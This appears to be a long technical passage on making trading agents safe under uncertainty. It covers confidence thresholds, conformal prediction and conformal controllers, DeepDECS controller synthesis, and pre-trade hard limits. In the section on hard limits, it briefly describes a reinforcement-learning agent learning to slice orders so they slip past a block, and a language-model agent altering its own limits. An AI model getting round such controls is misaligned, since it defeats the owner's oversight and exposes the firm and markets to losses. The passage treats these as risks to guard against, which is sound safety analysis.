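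Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so it can't correct every kind of error. In Dehkordi and colleagues' test, it reduced one commercial model's calibration error from 0.260 to 0.155, which is still large. A temperature fitted in a calm month may also be wrong in a volatile one. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier experiments in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the data changed.

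### Fewer trades, better predictions

With a confidence threshold, the agent acts only if the highest class probability exceeds a set value. A developer can also feed this check into a formally verified controller. The share of predictions that pass is the coverage. Linna and colleagues tested thresholds on their message-based network, LOBERT, and on DeepLOB, using Nasdaq data from September 2015. These are the results for predictions ten messages ahead.

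| Threshold | LOBERT: F1 | LOBERT: coverage | DeepLOB: F1 | DeepLOB: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 100% | 0.44 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 79% | 0.46 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 47% | 0.49 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 29% | 0.48 | 50% |

DeepLOB gave half of its predictions a probability above 0.9, yet its F1-score on them was only 0.48. A confidence threshold is nearly useless for a network like that. LOBERT's confidence, however, did separate easy cases from hard ones.

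A newer network's confidence scores are also a good guide to which of its predictions are right. *UQ-LOB* (Edward Manoharan, Baltakys and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the size of a price movement and the uncertainty of that forecast, then divides the first by the second to get a confidence score. The test covered seven cryptocurrencies in the first half of February 2026. Keeping only the most confident tenth of predictions raised the average F1-score for rises and falls from 0.42 to 0.57 five seconds ahead, and from 0.40 to 0.51 fifteen seconds ahead. Some of that gain is automatic, because confident predictions mostly precede real movements, which leaves fewer cases where the network could mistake a stable price for a rise or fall.

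Edward Manoharan and colleagues also report F1-scores of 0.88 for falls and 0.83 for rises in the most confident 1% of predictions, but these scores cover only movements that turned out to be large, which an agent can't know beforehand. The margins were too narrow for extreme outcomes. Ranges meant to contain 95% of movements contained about 90%, so movements fell outside them almost twice as often as stated. They did not test whether the predictions would make money.

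*Trading via Selective Classification* (Chalkidis and Savani, 2021), an older backtest of abstention, did measure profit. It predicted half-hourly price changes in five metal futures with data from 2011 to 2019. Abstention improved accuracy in all 32 comparisons. Among the models that chose only between up and down, an LSTM was the most accurate. Its accuracy rose from 53.7% to 56.5% when it acted on 38% of its predictions, but it still lost money after modest trading costs. A simpler network that abstained had an accuracy of 55.2% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.33, compared with a Sharpe ratio of −0.35 when it traded on every prediction.

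Recent tests on real prices are more discouraging. *Short-horizon mean reversion in cryptocurrency markets* (2026) examined 183 cryptocurrency pairs and found no threshold at which any of them earned 5 basis points per trade, its estimate of the cost of trading with orders that wait to be filled. Stricter thresholds reduced the number of opportunities faster than they raised the profit on each. In *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (2026), a strategy for 82 shares that abstained when its signals disagreed grew 14.2% a year, compared with 14.4% for holding equal amounts of each share.

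The most confident trades in Dehkordi and colleagues' study had a Sharpe ratio of 1.88 before costs and −0.38 after costs of 10 basis points for each purchase or sale. Even good confidence estimates can fail to help. One of the commercial models was most confident about news that other traders had already acted on. In the most confident tenth of its forecasts, the overnight price move in the predicted direction was more than four times the average for all its forecasts, but there was no such gain after the market opened, which was the earliest an agent could have traded.

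### Prediction sets

Giving several possible answers is another way to show that a network's prediction is uncertain. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, turns any predictor's output into a set that contains the true answer with a chosen frequency.

Suppose a developer wants the set to include the true outcome 90% of the time and has 99 past predictions on data not used in training. For each prediction, the developer subtracts the probability the network gave to the true outcome from 1, then sorts the results from smallest to largest. If the 90th is 0.72, every new set contains all classes with a probability of at least 0.28. When the network gives probabilities of 0.55 for "up", 0.30 for "stable" and 0.15 for "down", the set is "up or stable" and the agent does nothing. When the probabilities are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, the set is "up" alone and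 the agent buys.

This works even if the network's probabilities are badly calibrated. If the new case is like the old ones, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. If the network forecasts the price change itself, the same method gives an interval, and the agent trades only if the interval is entirely above or entirely below zero.

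However, the 90% applies to all sets together, and the sets that lead to trades can be wrong more often. Suppose that of 1,000 sets, 700 contain all three classes and so are always right, while 300 contain a single class and 100 of those are wrong. Coverage is 90%, but a third of the agent's trades rest on a wrong prediction. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, call the relationship between coverage guarantees and decision makers' goals "murky".

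### Why market data break the guarantee

The argument about 100 equally likely places requires exchangeable data. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines data as exchangeable if shuffling the observations leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. Market data aren't exchangeable, because volatile hours cluster and the relationships between inputs and prices change.

If forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 basis points, a 90% interval extends about 8.2 basis points on each side of the forecast. If volatility then doubles, the same interval contains only 59% of outcomes. The agent is therefore most likely to rely on a bad forecast when prices are moving most.

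*ARTEMIS* (2026), a forecasting system for financial markets, deals with this by recalculating the interval from a moving window of recent errors, but when volatility first rises, the window still contains mostly calm data. Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, instead widens the interval after every miss and narrows it slightly after every hit. In the long run, the share of misses approaches the chosen level whatever the market does.

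But not every miss hurts a trader. If an agent buys and the price rises much further than forecast, the outcome lies outside the interval, so the method makes the agent more cautious even though the trade was very profitable. The method also widens the interval after misses in hours when the agent held nothing.

### Conformal decision theory

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust the agent's decisions directly, according to how much they lose. A number λ sets how bold the agent is. After each step, a program they call a conformal controller updates it:

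λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η × (ε − loss(t))

Here ε is the average loss the owner accepts, η sets the size of the adjustments, and each loss is between 0 and 1. The agent takes more risk after a loss below ε and less after a loss above it.

In the trading example, λ determines the width of an interval around the forecast return. The interval widens from zero at λ = 1, where the agent always trades, to infinity at λ = 0, where it never trades. At λ = 0.5 and an hourly volatility of 48 basis points, the forecast must be at least 32 basis points from zero for the agent to trade.

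Suppose a loss of 1 on the scale means 1% of the account, ε is 0.1, η is 0.05, and the agent starts at λ = 0.5. It earns money in the first hour, then loses 0.8% in the second and 0.3% in the third.

| Hour | λ | Smallest forecast it trades on (basis points) | Loss | Update | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 32.1 | 0 | +0.05 × 0.1 | 0.505 |
| 2 | 0.505 | 31.7 | 0.8 | −0.05 × 0.7 | 0.470 |
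| 3 | 0.470 | 34.4 | 0.3 | −0.05 × 0.2 | 0.460 |

In the fourth hour, the agent needs a forecast of at least 35.2 basis points.

Lekeufack and colleagues prove that after t steps

average loss ≤ ε + [(λ(1) − λsafe) / η + K] / t

The extra term shrinks towards zero as t grows. The proof needs no assumption about how prices behave, so the bound holds even if an opponent chooses them to hurt the agent.

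The proof starts by adding up all the updates, which gives

average loss = ε + (λ(1) − λ(t+1)) / (η × t)

In the example, that is 0.1 + 0.04 / 0.15, or 0.37, which matches the average of 0, 0.8 and 0.3. The average loss can therefore stay well above ε only if λ keeps falling. But λ can't fall forever, because of a condition that Lekeufack and colleagues call "eventually safe". The condition requires a level λsafe and a number of steps K such that an agent that stays at or below λsafe for K steps has an average loss of at most ε over those steps, whatever happens in the market. After those K steps, λ is therefore no lower than when they began. It moves by at most η per step, so it never drops below λsafe − K × η. Putting that value into the equation gives the bound.

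If the example agent can leave the market at once, λsafe is 0, K is 1 and the extra term is 11 / t. The average loss could still be twice the accepted level after 110 hours, but at most 10% above it after 1,100 hours.

### The simulated trading experiment

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the controller on an artificial share in 100 simulated runs of five years each. The share grew by an average of 8% a year with a volatility of 20%, roughly like the S&P 500. Every hour the agent could buy, sell short or do nothing, with no trading costs. The correlation between its forecasts and the true returns was either 0.1 (a good predictor) or −0.05 (a bad one). The loss limit was 25% a year, or about 1.4 basis points an hour.

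The controller was compared with three alternatives: greedy trading (acting on every forecast), buying and holding the share, and adaptive conformal inference with 90% coverage. The controller's losses stayed at the limit with both predictors. With the good predictor, only greedy trading earned a higher return, and it broke the limit. Adaptive conformal inference kept losses far below the limit but gave up much of the possible gain.

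The paper shows these results only as graphs, but the settings are simple enough to calculate what each method should achieve in an average year. The figures below ignore compounding and assume each method has settled at a constant level of caution.

| Method | Losses, good predictor | Return, good predictor | Losses, bad predictor | Return, bad predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy trading | 300% | 67% | 350% | −34% |
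| Conformal controller | 25% | 17% | 25% | −6% |
| Buy and hold | 330% | 8% | 330% | 8% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 6% | 6% | 7% | −2% |

Losses can exceed 100% because the experiment adds up the losses from losing hours without subtracting the gains from winning ones. Someone who just held the share would lose 330% a year by this measure while gaining 8% overall. The 25% limit is therefore much stricter than it sounds, and the controller meets it by trading in only about one hour in ten.

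With the bad predictor, the controller loses money every year and never stops trading. After any hour with a loss below the limit, it lets the agent take more risk, so over time the agent uses up its whole loss allowance, even when the forecasts are worse than useless. Not trading would have been better, but the controller cannot detect this because it does not take profits into account. Lekeufack and colleagues state that their method gives no guarantee about profits.

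The good predictor is also unrealistically good, since trading greedily on it gives a Sharpe ratio above 3. The controller gains about 10 basis points per trade on average, so round-trip costs above that would wipe out its profit. The simulated returns are independent, with constant volatility and no sudden jumps. The bound would hold in a much harsher market, but this experiment did not test the method in one.

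### What the guarantee means for a trader

The bound limits an average, so it allows a very large loss in a single hour. An agent that loses 20% of its account in one hour stays within a 25% yearly limit if its other losses add up to less than 5%. The controller makes the agent more cautious only after the loss. An hourly update would come far too late in a fall as fast as the flash crash of 2010.

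Scaling losses from 0 to 1 is also difficult because the owner has to decide what counts as the largest loss. In the example, the scale stops at a loss of 1% of the account, so the extra term allows additional losses of up to 11 × 1%, or 11% of the account, over the agent's lifetime. But a loss of 10% in one hour then counts as only 1%. If the owner extends the scale to 10%, that loss counts in full, but the extra term allows additional losses of up to 110% of the account, so the bound no longer rules out ruin. A larger η reduces this allowance but makes the agent's behaviour swing more sharply.

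The method also depends on a safe action being available. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024), which applies the method to robots, repeats the assumption that sufficiently cautious decisions exist. Even standing still may not be safe for a robot. In Lekeufack and colleagues' navigation test, pedestrians sometimes walked into a robot that had stopped. A trading agent with no position can't lose anything by waiting, but one with a position has to sell it before waiting is safe.

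Suppose selling always takes less than an hour, but the agent could lose the maximum of 1 in that time. With ε at 0.1, it needs ten hours at the safe level to bring the average down to ε, so K is 10 instead of 1 and the extra term rises from 11 / t to 20 / t. If the exchange halts trading or no one is buying, there may be no limit on how long the sale takes. No value of K then satisfies the condition, and the guarantee does not apply.

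### Learning from results in real markets

*When Alpha Breaks* (Sanderink, 2026) tested a related idea on up to 100 American shares linked to AI, with data from 2016 to early 2025. A program built from decision trees ranked the shares by expected return over the next 20 trading days, and a separate gate decided whether to trade at all, based on how well recent rankings had worked. Given one day on which the ranking would work and one on which it would fail, the gate scored the first higher 72% of the time. A gate based on the VIX, a common measure of expected market volatility, did so only 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A firm that watches only volatility may therefore miss a failing model, as may a firm that relies on the input monitors discussed earlier. The gate based on recent rankings also reacts with a delay, because a 20-day forecast can't be checked until the 20 days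 have passed.

Reducing each position according to its uncertainty worked badly because the strongest signals also tended to be the most uncertain. Limiting only the most uncertain 15% did better. The size of the improvement is unclear because the resulting strategy's Sharpe ratio over the whole period is 1.88 in the paper's abstract but 0.88 in its introduction.

*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) extends conformal decision theory to limit the average loss over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 15% of days, again without assumptions about the market. Rare events take longer to learn from, so the extra term in this bound shrinks with the square root of the number of steps. Over 10,000 steps it falls to a hundredth of its starting size, while the extra term in the original bound falls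 to a ten-thousandth.

They tested it on real daily data from 1991 to 2025, where λ was the fraction of a portfolio invested in the S&P 500 and the rest was in US government bonds. The target was an average loss of 1% on the worst 15% of days. Losses stayed close to the target over the whole period and rose modestly during crises such as 2008, when the controller moved money out of stocks. The test used no price predictor and measured risk rather than profit.

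This protects better than a limit on the overall average, but it still limits only an average. The worst 15% of a trading year is about 38 days. A 10% loss on one of those days still meets the target if losses on the other 37 average less than 0.76%.

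## Verifying the predictor and the decision rule together

Conformal controllers make an agent more cautious after it has lost money, whereas formal verification happens before the agent sends its first order. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property in every situation that a model of the system covers. Engineers can prove, for instance, that ordinary code never sends an order for more than 1,000 shares. For neural networks, most methods prove a narrower property called local robustness, which means that small changes to a given input don't change the predicted class.

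### What a robustness proof leaves out

One way to prove local robustness is to show that no input change up to a given size can eliminate the top score's lead. Suppose the network's score for "up" leads the next-best score by 0.6, and engineers have calculated from the weights that this lead can shrink by at most 10 times the size of a change to the input. The factor of 10 is a Lipschitz constant. A change of size 0.05 then reduces the lead by at most 0.5, so the prediction stays "up".

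The proof shows that the prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. A network that outputs "up" for every input is perfectly robust but has no predictive value. Even when a stable "up" prediction is correct, the agent loses money if the price rises by less than the spread, or if the decision rule buys far too many shares.

A trader's idea of a small change may also differ from the mathematical one. The single-share orders in Wu and colleagues' test look trivial to a trader but shift many entries of the usual order-book input, so a proof that covers only tiny changes to the input would not cover them. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) also notes that verifying the network itself generally works only for networks of modest size.

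Calinescu and colleagues use robustness differently in DeepDECS. They treat a robust prediction as more likely to be right, measure how much more likely, and calculate how the whole system behaves when the network makes errors at the measured rates. The method has three stages.

### Stage 1: error rates for each check result

A runtime check is a test that the system runs on every prediction and that either passes or fails. Calinescu and colleagues used two. One passes if the network's confidence, after calibration, is at least 0.8. The other passes if the prediction is robust to input changes of size 0.05. With n checks there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of results, and DeepDECS builds a separate confusion matrix for each. It then calculates

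p(k, k′, v) = C(k, k′, v) / N(k)

Here C(k, k′, v) is the number of test cases of true class k that the network classified as k′ with check result v, and N(k) is the total number of test cases of class k. The table gives the counts for the robot's collision predictor with the confidence check alone, on 49,000 simulated test cases.

| True situation | Check | Predicted collision | Predicted no collision |
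|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | Passed | 2,302 | 180 |
| Collision course | Failed | 2,786 | 353 |
| No collision course | Passed | 1,266 | 25,095 |
| No collision course | Failed | 8,447 | 8,571 |

The robot was on a collision course in 5,621 cases. In 180 of these, the network missed the collision and the check passed, which gives a probability of 0.032. The check makes the biggest difference when there is no danger, where the network is right 95% of the time if the check passes but only 50% of the time if the check fails.

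Anyone who uses the method should follow the formula rather than the paper's worked example. The example divides each count by its row total, which gives the accuracy within each group. The next stage needs probabilities that add up to 1 for each true class, but the example's add up to 2.

### Stage 2: a Markov chain that includes the errors

A Markov chain is a set of states linked by fixed probabilities, in which the next state depends only on the present one. The engineer starts with a chain for a system that perceives everything correctly. In the robot's chain, another moving object is nearby with probability 0.8, and if one is, the robot is on a collision course with probability 0.25. The robot either waits for 5 time units and looks again, or travels to the next waypoint, which takes about 10 time units.

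DeepDECS then replaces perfect perception with the measured error rates by multiplying two probabilities:

P(truth k, prediction k′, check result v) = P(truth k) × p(k, k′, v)

For a missed collision that passes the check, this is 0.25 × 0.032, or 0.008. The new chain includes the true situation so that collisions can be counted, but the controller's decision may depend only on the prediction and the check result. The project page, *DeepDECS*, offers a free tool that makes this change automatically.

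The chain represents the network only by its error rates. The method therefore works for a network of any size, but its results depend on those rates being right.

### Stage 3: searching for a controller

With one check, a controller for the robot consists of four numbers, which are the probabilities of waiting for each combination of prediction and check result. Trying every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 gives 14,641 controllers. For each one, a program called a probabilistic model checker calculates the probability of a journey without a collision and the expected journey time. It solves equations that link the states, so its results don't have the random error of a simulation. DeepDECS discards every controller that fails the stated requirement, which for the robot was a probability of at least 0.9 of avoiding a collision. From the rest, it keeps the Pareto-optimal controllers, which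 are those that no other controller beats on both safety and time.

Calinescu and colleagues prove that any result a controller can achieve with the network's imperfect perception is also achievable with perfect perception. Before training a predictor, a trading firm could therefore check whether perfect predictions would meet its profit requirement after costs. If they would not, no network's predictions will meet it either.

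Another of their theorems shows that if a controller meets the requirements with n checks, then some controller with one more check also meets them and does equally well on every objective. This is because the new controller can make the same decision whether the extra check passes or fails. The probabilities of the two results then add up to the old probability, so the system behaves as before. A check that is usually wrong can even help, because the controller can do the opposite of what its result indicates.

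The theorem assumes that the error rates are exact, but in practice they are estimated from test data that each check splits into smaller groups. Suppose a worthless check randomly divides 200 predictions, 61% of them right, into two halves. The difference in accuracy between the halves has a standard deviation of about seven percentage points, and the search would treat that difference as real. A developer who tries many checks on the same data may therefore select one that looks useful only by chance, as can happen with backtests.

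The theorem also leaves out the time that the checks take. On an ordinary laptop, the confidence check took 0.2 milliseconds, but running both checks on the larger of the two test networks took 110 milliseconds, which is more than a fifth of the horizon for predictions about half a second ahead.

### Results for the robot and for drivers

Calinescu and colleagues trained the collision predictor on simulated data. Without any checks, it recognised 91% of collision courses and 78% of safe situations. Each check improved the available trade-offs between safety and journey time, and using both improved them most.

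The other case was a system for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, and the controller chooses among eight combinations of light, sound and vibration alerts. The data came from people in a driving simulator. Over a 45-minute trip, the controller must keep both a risk score and a nuisance score below set limits. The system checks the driver every four seconds, and each check adds 4 to the risk score if the driver is inattentive and 1 if semi-attentive. The risk limit of 100 therefore allows the driver to be inattentive at 25 of the trip's 675 checks.

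A genetic algorithm searched for good controllers because there were too many to try them all. It ran for five hours on five processors. The search may have missed better controllers, but the model checker calculated the scores of those the algorithm found.

*Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives the average distance between these results and the best ones possible with perfect perception. Smaller distances are better, and they can be compared only within a column.

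| Checks used | Robot | Driver system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 300 |
| Confidence | 0.14 | 48 |
| Robustness | 0.13 | 78 |
| Both | 0.11 | 41 |

Whichever check was used first produced most of the improvement. For comparison, the researchers also designed controllers as if the network were always right. Their predicted results differed considerably from what they would actually deliver.

They also ran the robot's controllers in the simulator, on journeys of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 waypoints. The gap between calculated and simulated results shrank quickly as the journeys got longer. This confirms that the chain describes the simulator well. But the simulator had also produced the training and test data, so the experiment can't show how the robot would perform in a real warehouse.

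Neither system is a trading agent. To use the method in a market, a developer would need a chain whose states describe an account.

### An illustrative trading agent

In a hypothetical example, an agent receives one prediction per period. Each trade wins or loses one unit of money, and the agent stops when it is 3 units ahead or 3 behind. A runtime check passes half of the predictions. Those that pass are 70% accurate and the rest are 52% accurate, so overall accuracy is 61%.

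The chain has seven states, from −3 to +3. Let h(i) be the probability of reaching +3 first from a balance of i, and p the accuracy of the predictions the agent trades on. Then

h(i) = p × h(i + 1) + (1 − p) × h(i − 1)

with h(3) = 1 and h(−3) = 0. For an agent that starts at zero, the solution is

h(0) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)³)

Skipping a prediction leaves the balance unchanged, so it affects how long the agent takes but not its final balance. The expected number of trades is 3 × (2h(0) − 1) / (2p − 1). If the agent trades on everything, h(0) is 0.79 and it takes about 8 periods. If it trades only on predictions that pass the check, h(0) rises to 0.93, but it takes about 13 periods. A DeepDECS-style search would also try controllers that trade on some of the predictions that fail the check.

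| Share of failed-check predictions traded | Accuracy of trades | Chance of reaching +3 first | Expected periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 61% | 0.79 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 64% | 0.85 | 10.0 |
| 20% | 67% | 0.89 | 11.6 |
| 10% | 68% | 0.91 | 12.2 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.93 | 12.8 |

If the owner requires a chance of at least 0.9, only the last two rows remain, and the choice between them depends on how much the owner values speed.

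The safest controller here, which trades only on checked predictions, earns an average of 0.20 units per period. Trading on every prediction earns 0.22, because even the weak predictions are right slightly more often than wrong. A trading cost of more than 0.04 units per trade would make the safest controller the more profitable of the two. With the larger costs of the earlier example, where the break-even accuracy was 70%, the agent's chance of reaching the upper limit first would be close to one half rather than 0.93. The figures in the table leave out trading costs, but a developer can add them to the chain.

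### When the test data no longer fit

Suppose the market changes and the accuracy of the checked predictions falls from 70% to 55%. The agent still trades only when the check passes, but its chance of reaching +3 first drops to 65%, and its chance of ending at −3 rises from 7% to 35%. The original calculation was correct for the earlier market, but its assumption of 70% accuracy no longer holds.

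This dependence on representative test data is the method's main weakness, as Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is an outdoor vision system trained in summer and used in winter, when snow has changed the landscape. A market may change faster than the seasons, and without any visible sign.

The owner would also notice the drop in accuracy too late. By the earlier calculation for falling accuracy, detecting a drop from 70% to 55% takes about 60 checked predictions. At 55% accuracy, the agent reaches one of its limits after about nine trades. If the owner restarts it each time, it will have reached a limit about seven times before the drop is statistically clear.

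Once the owner has measured the new error rates, running the search again is still useful because it would show that no controller in the table reaches the required 0.9. Even the most cautious one reaches only 0.65. The owner would then have to improve the predictor, relax the requirement or stop trading.

### A robot that repairs itself

Fan and Lin (2025), in *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*, automated the whole process of measuring, retraining and searching again. Their system, SADeepDECS, has two copies of the network, one making predictions and the other available for retraining. Every 1,250 steps, a monitor examines the last 1,000 predictions. If accuracy has fallen below 90%, or the system no longer meets its safety or time requirement, the spare copy trains on recent mistakes mixed with older data. If it then reaches 80% accuracy on test data, the system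 measures its error rates, uses the model checker to find a new controller, and swaps the two copies.

A worked example shows why verifying the predictor and the decision rule together may be necessary. The original network recognised 95% of collision courses, and the model checker calculated a 93.5% probability of finishing a step without a collision. After the inputs shifted, the network recognised only 8% of collision courses, and the calculated probability fell to 78.8% with the same controller.

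These two figures also depend heavily on how the chain is written. The published probabilities reproduce both figures if the chain keeps the robot marked as on a collision course after the other robot has left. If the chain removes the mark at that point, the same calculation gives 98.7% before the shift and 79.1% after it, a drop of almost 20 percentage points instead of 15. A model checker cannot detect a mistake of this kind, because it analyses whatever chain the engineer has written.

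Fan and Lin then simulated about 150,000 steps. The other robot's position and movement varied over the whole possible range in one experiment and drifted over time in the other. The initial training data covered only a tiny part of the possible range. The table compares the self-repairing system with random guessing and with the same system without repair.

| Experiment | Method | Accuracy | Safety | Average time |
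|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full range | With repair | 85.9% | 90.5% | 11.9 |
| Full range | Without repair | 68.6% | 78.6% | 11.8 |
| Full range | Random guessing | 50.1% | 81.2% | 14.3 |
| Drifting | With repair | 80.2% | 91.3% | 12.0 |
| Drifting | Without repair | 70.6% | 82.5% | 11.8 |
| Drifting | Random guessing | 50.0% | 84.1% | 14.4 |

Repair raised average safety to just above the required 90%. Without repair, the robot predicted correctly far more often than one that guessed, but it was less safe. The guessing robot took longer, so it probably avoided collisions by waiting more.

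The experiment favours repair because its network had seen only a tiny part of the range, so almost any new data would improve it. A trading network, however, may have nothing left to learn if rivals' trades have already removed the pattern it relied on. Average accuracy in the experiment stayed below 90%, the level below which a repair is triggered, so the system was probably retraining for much of the run. The data used to measure the new error rates are also not a representative sample, because they include a collection of the old network's mistakes.

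The approach suits trading better than robotics in one respect, because a firm that can check every prediction can measure new error rates without taking any risk.

### How certain the error rates are

DeepDECS treats each measured error rate as the true one. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), which shares some authors with DeepDECS, also calculates confidence intervals. It analyses an experimental Boeing system that uses camera images to keep an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway, with error rates from 11,108 images. The method gives a range, rather than a single value, for the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. This range reflects how many images were used to estimate each error rate.

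Applying the same idea to the trading example shows how much test data a firm needs. The table assumes that the checked predictions in the test data are independent and that 70% of them were right.

| Checked predictions in the test data | 95% interval for accuracy | Chance of reaching +3 first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% to 79% | 0.793 to 0.981 |
| 1,000 | 67% to 73% | 0.895 to 0.951 |
| 10,000 | 69% to 71% | 0.918 to 0.935 |

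With 100 predictions, the firm can't rule out that the cautious agent is no better than an agent that trades on every prediction was expected to be. The firm needs about 1,300 predictions for the whole interval to lie above 0.9.

Intervals for larger chains take much more computation. Păsăreanu and colleagues could calculate the basic probability for 30 steps of taxiing in less than a tenth of a second, but could not compute intervals for more than four steps within two hours. An interval also accounts only for sampling error, not for later changes in the market.

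### Errors that come in runs

The chain assumes that prediction errors are independent given the true situation, but real errors often cluster. Suppose the trading agent's checked predictions are 85% accurate in some weeks and 55% accurate in others, equally often, and that each round of trading falls within one week. Average accuracy is still 70%, but the chance of reaching +3 first is 0.995 in good weeks and 0.65 in bad ones, which averages 0.82 instead of 0.93. The agent therefore ends at −3 about two and a half times as often as the chain predicts.

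Clustering can also defeat a safety mechanism. In the taxiing study, 82% of images passed a runtime check. If an image failed, the system took another, and after several failures in a row it handed control to a pilot or another backup. If failures were independent, the probability of three in a row would be about 0.6%. But if fog caused the first failure, the next image will probably fail too. A trading agent that skips a doubtful prediction and tries again a tenth of a second later has the same problem, because almost all of its input is unchanged.

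A partial solution is to measure error rates separately for each kind of condition. Watson and colleagues did this for the Boeing system, whose network estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. They then assumed that the aircraft very probably started straight and on the centre line, and calculated the worst-case probability that it would leave the permitted area during two successive stretches of taxiing.

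| Error rates used | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| One set for all images | 0.307 |

The single set of error rates gives a figure that is ten times too high for a bright journey and only slightly more than half the correct value for a dark journey. A trading firm that combines calm and volatile hours in one confusion matrix would make the same kind of mistake.

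Watson and colleagues also derive a limit for conditions that change in an unknown order. If the probability of failure in any single stretch is at most ε, the probability over k stretches is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

If a trading agent has at most a 2% chance of hitting its loss limit in any one hour, this rule gives at most a 15% chance over an eight-hour day, whatever the order of calm and volatile hours. The rule requires the 2% limit to still hold at the start of each hour, which it would not for an agent that carries its losses forward. The guarantee also covers only the market conditions for which the firm has test data.

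### A market that responds

A Markov chain can model how the environment reacts to what the system does. In the driver system, the probability that a driver becomes attentive depends on which alerts are on. The chain has 72 such probabilities, which Calinescu and colleagues estimated from historical data. A developer could likewise model the next price movement as depending on whether the agent has just bought.

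Estimating those probabilities is harder in a market because past data show how prices moved without the agent's orders. The probabilities may also change, since other traders can learn to exploit the agent. In the driver model, the alerts affect the driver's behaviour but not the network's error rates. A chain of this type therefore leaves out the case where the agent's own orders change the order book and cause an error in its next prediction.

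Păsăreanu and colleagues describe their analysis as "average-case" rather than worst-case, so its results may not hold against an attacker, who can choose unfavorable cases. Suppose a manipulator can turn one in ten of the checked predictions from right to wrong while the check still passes. Accuracy then falls from 70% to 60%, and the chance of reaching +3 first from 0.93 to 0.77. That is lower than the 0.79 for trading on every prediction without manipulation, so the manipulator removes the check's entire benefit.

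## Limits and stops outside the model

A hard limit is ordinary code between the agent and the exchange that blocks any order that is too large or too far from the market price, however confident the network's prediction. Unlike the calculations in the previous section, it doesn't depend on error rates staying at their measured levels. Engineers can test the code thoroughly enough to trust it because it has no learned part, and it stays the same when the firm retrains the network.

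### One order on its way to the exchange

Suppose a predictor predicts "up" and the decision rule sends an order to buy 300 shares at €10.02 or less in the example order book from the first section. The order goes through the firm's pre-trade controls, whose limits are invented for this example.

A price collar compares the order's price of €10.02 with a reference price, such as the mid-price of €10.01, and blocks any order more than 2% away. Size checks limit the order to 1,000 shares and €12,000. Another check detects whether an identical order was sent in the last second, and a message limit allows 50 new orders, changes and cancellations a second. The position limit is 2,000 shares and has to include open orders. If the agent owns 1,500 shares and is waiting to buy 400 more, this order for 300 could take it to 2,200, so the control blocks it. A loss limit stops the agent for the day once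 it has lost €200.

| Control | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | A price of €100.20 instead of €10.02 | Buying that moves the price, and the reference price with it, a little at a time |
| Maximum size | An order for 30,000 shares instead of 300 | The same 30,000 shares in 100 orders |
| Duplicate check | The same order sent again and again | Repeated orders that differ by one share |
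| Message limit | A loop that sends thousands of orders a second | A mistake repeated every ten seconds |
| Position limit | Steady buying on false "up" predictions | Buying and selling in turn at a loss |
| Loss limit | Any fault, once it has cost enough | Losses that stay just below the limit every day |
| Exchange's price band | Trades far from recent prices, whoever causes them | Losses while the price hardly moves |

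Most of the gaps come from checking orders one at a time. If each of an agent's ten buy orders raises the price by 1.5%, every order can pass a 2% price collar while the share price rises 16% in total. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) therefore asks firms that split a large order into pieces to check the running total as well as each piece, in case the program that sends them gets stuck in a loop.

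ESMA also distinguishes hard blocks, which traders can't override, from soft blocks, which warn a trader who may then continue. Soft blocks work poorly for an autonomous agent. If the order waits for a person, a prediction about the next second is worthless by the time they respond. If software dismisses the warning instead, the block does nothing. ESMA adds that traders should not get around a hard block by slicing the order. An agent trained by reinforcement learning might learn to do this on its own, because only orders small enough to pass the block can earn rewards.

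The agent must also be unable to change its limits. A small network that outputs three probabilities can't change its position limit, but a language-model agent with access to the firm's systems might be able to. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, has suggested that autonomous AI agents may need new kinds of oversight, including restrictions on their system access, according to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

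The exchange applies the last check. During most of the day, shares in most large American companies can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 usually halts the whole stock market for 15 minutes. These measures protect other traders more than the agent's owner, who can lose a great deal without moving the price by 5%.

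### Small, plausible, wrong trades

Suppose the agent wrongly predicts a price rise, buys 100 shares at €10.02, sells them at €10.00, and repeats this every ten seconds. Each order has a sensible size and price, and the position never exceeds 100 shares, so only the daily loss limit of €200 stops the agent, after 100 round trips and about 17 minutes. If the agent trades less often and loses €190 a day, it never reaches that limit, and it loses €3,800 over 20 days. A firm therefore also needs a limit on drawdown over weeks.

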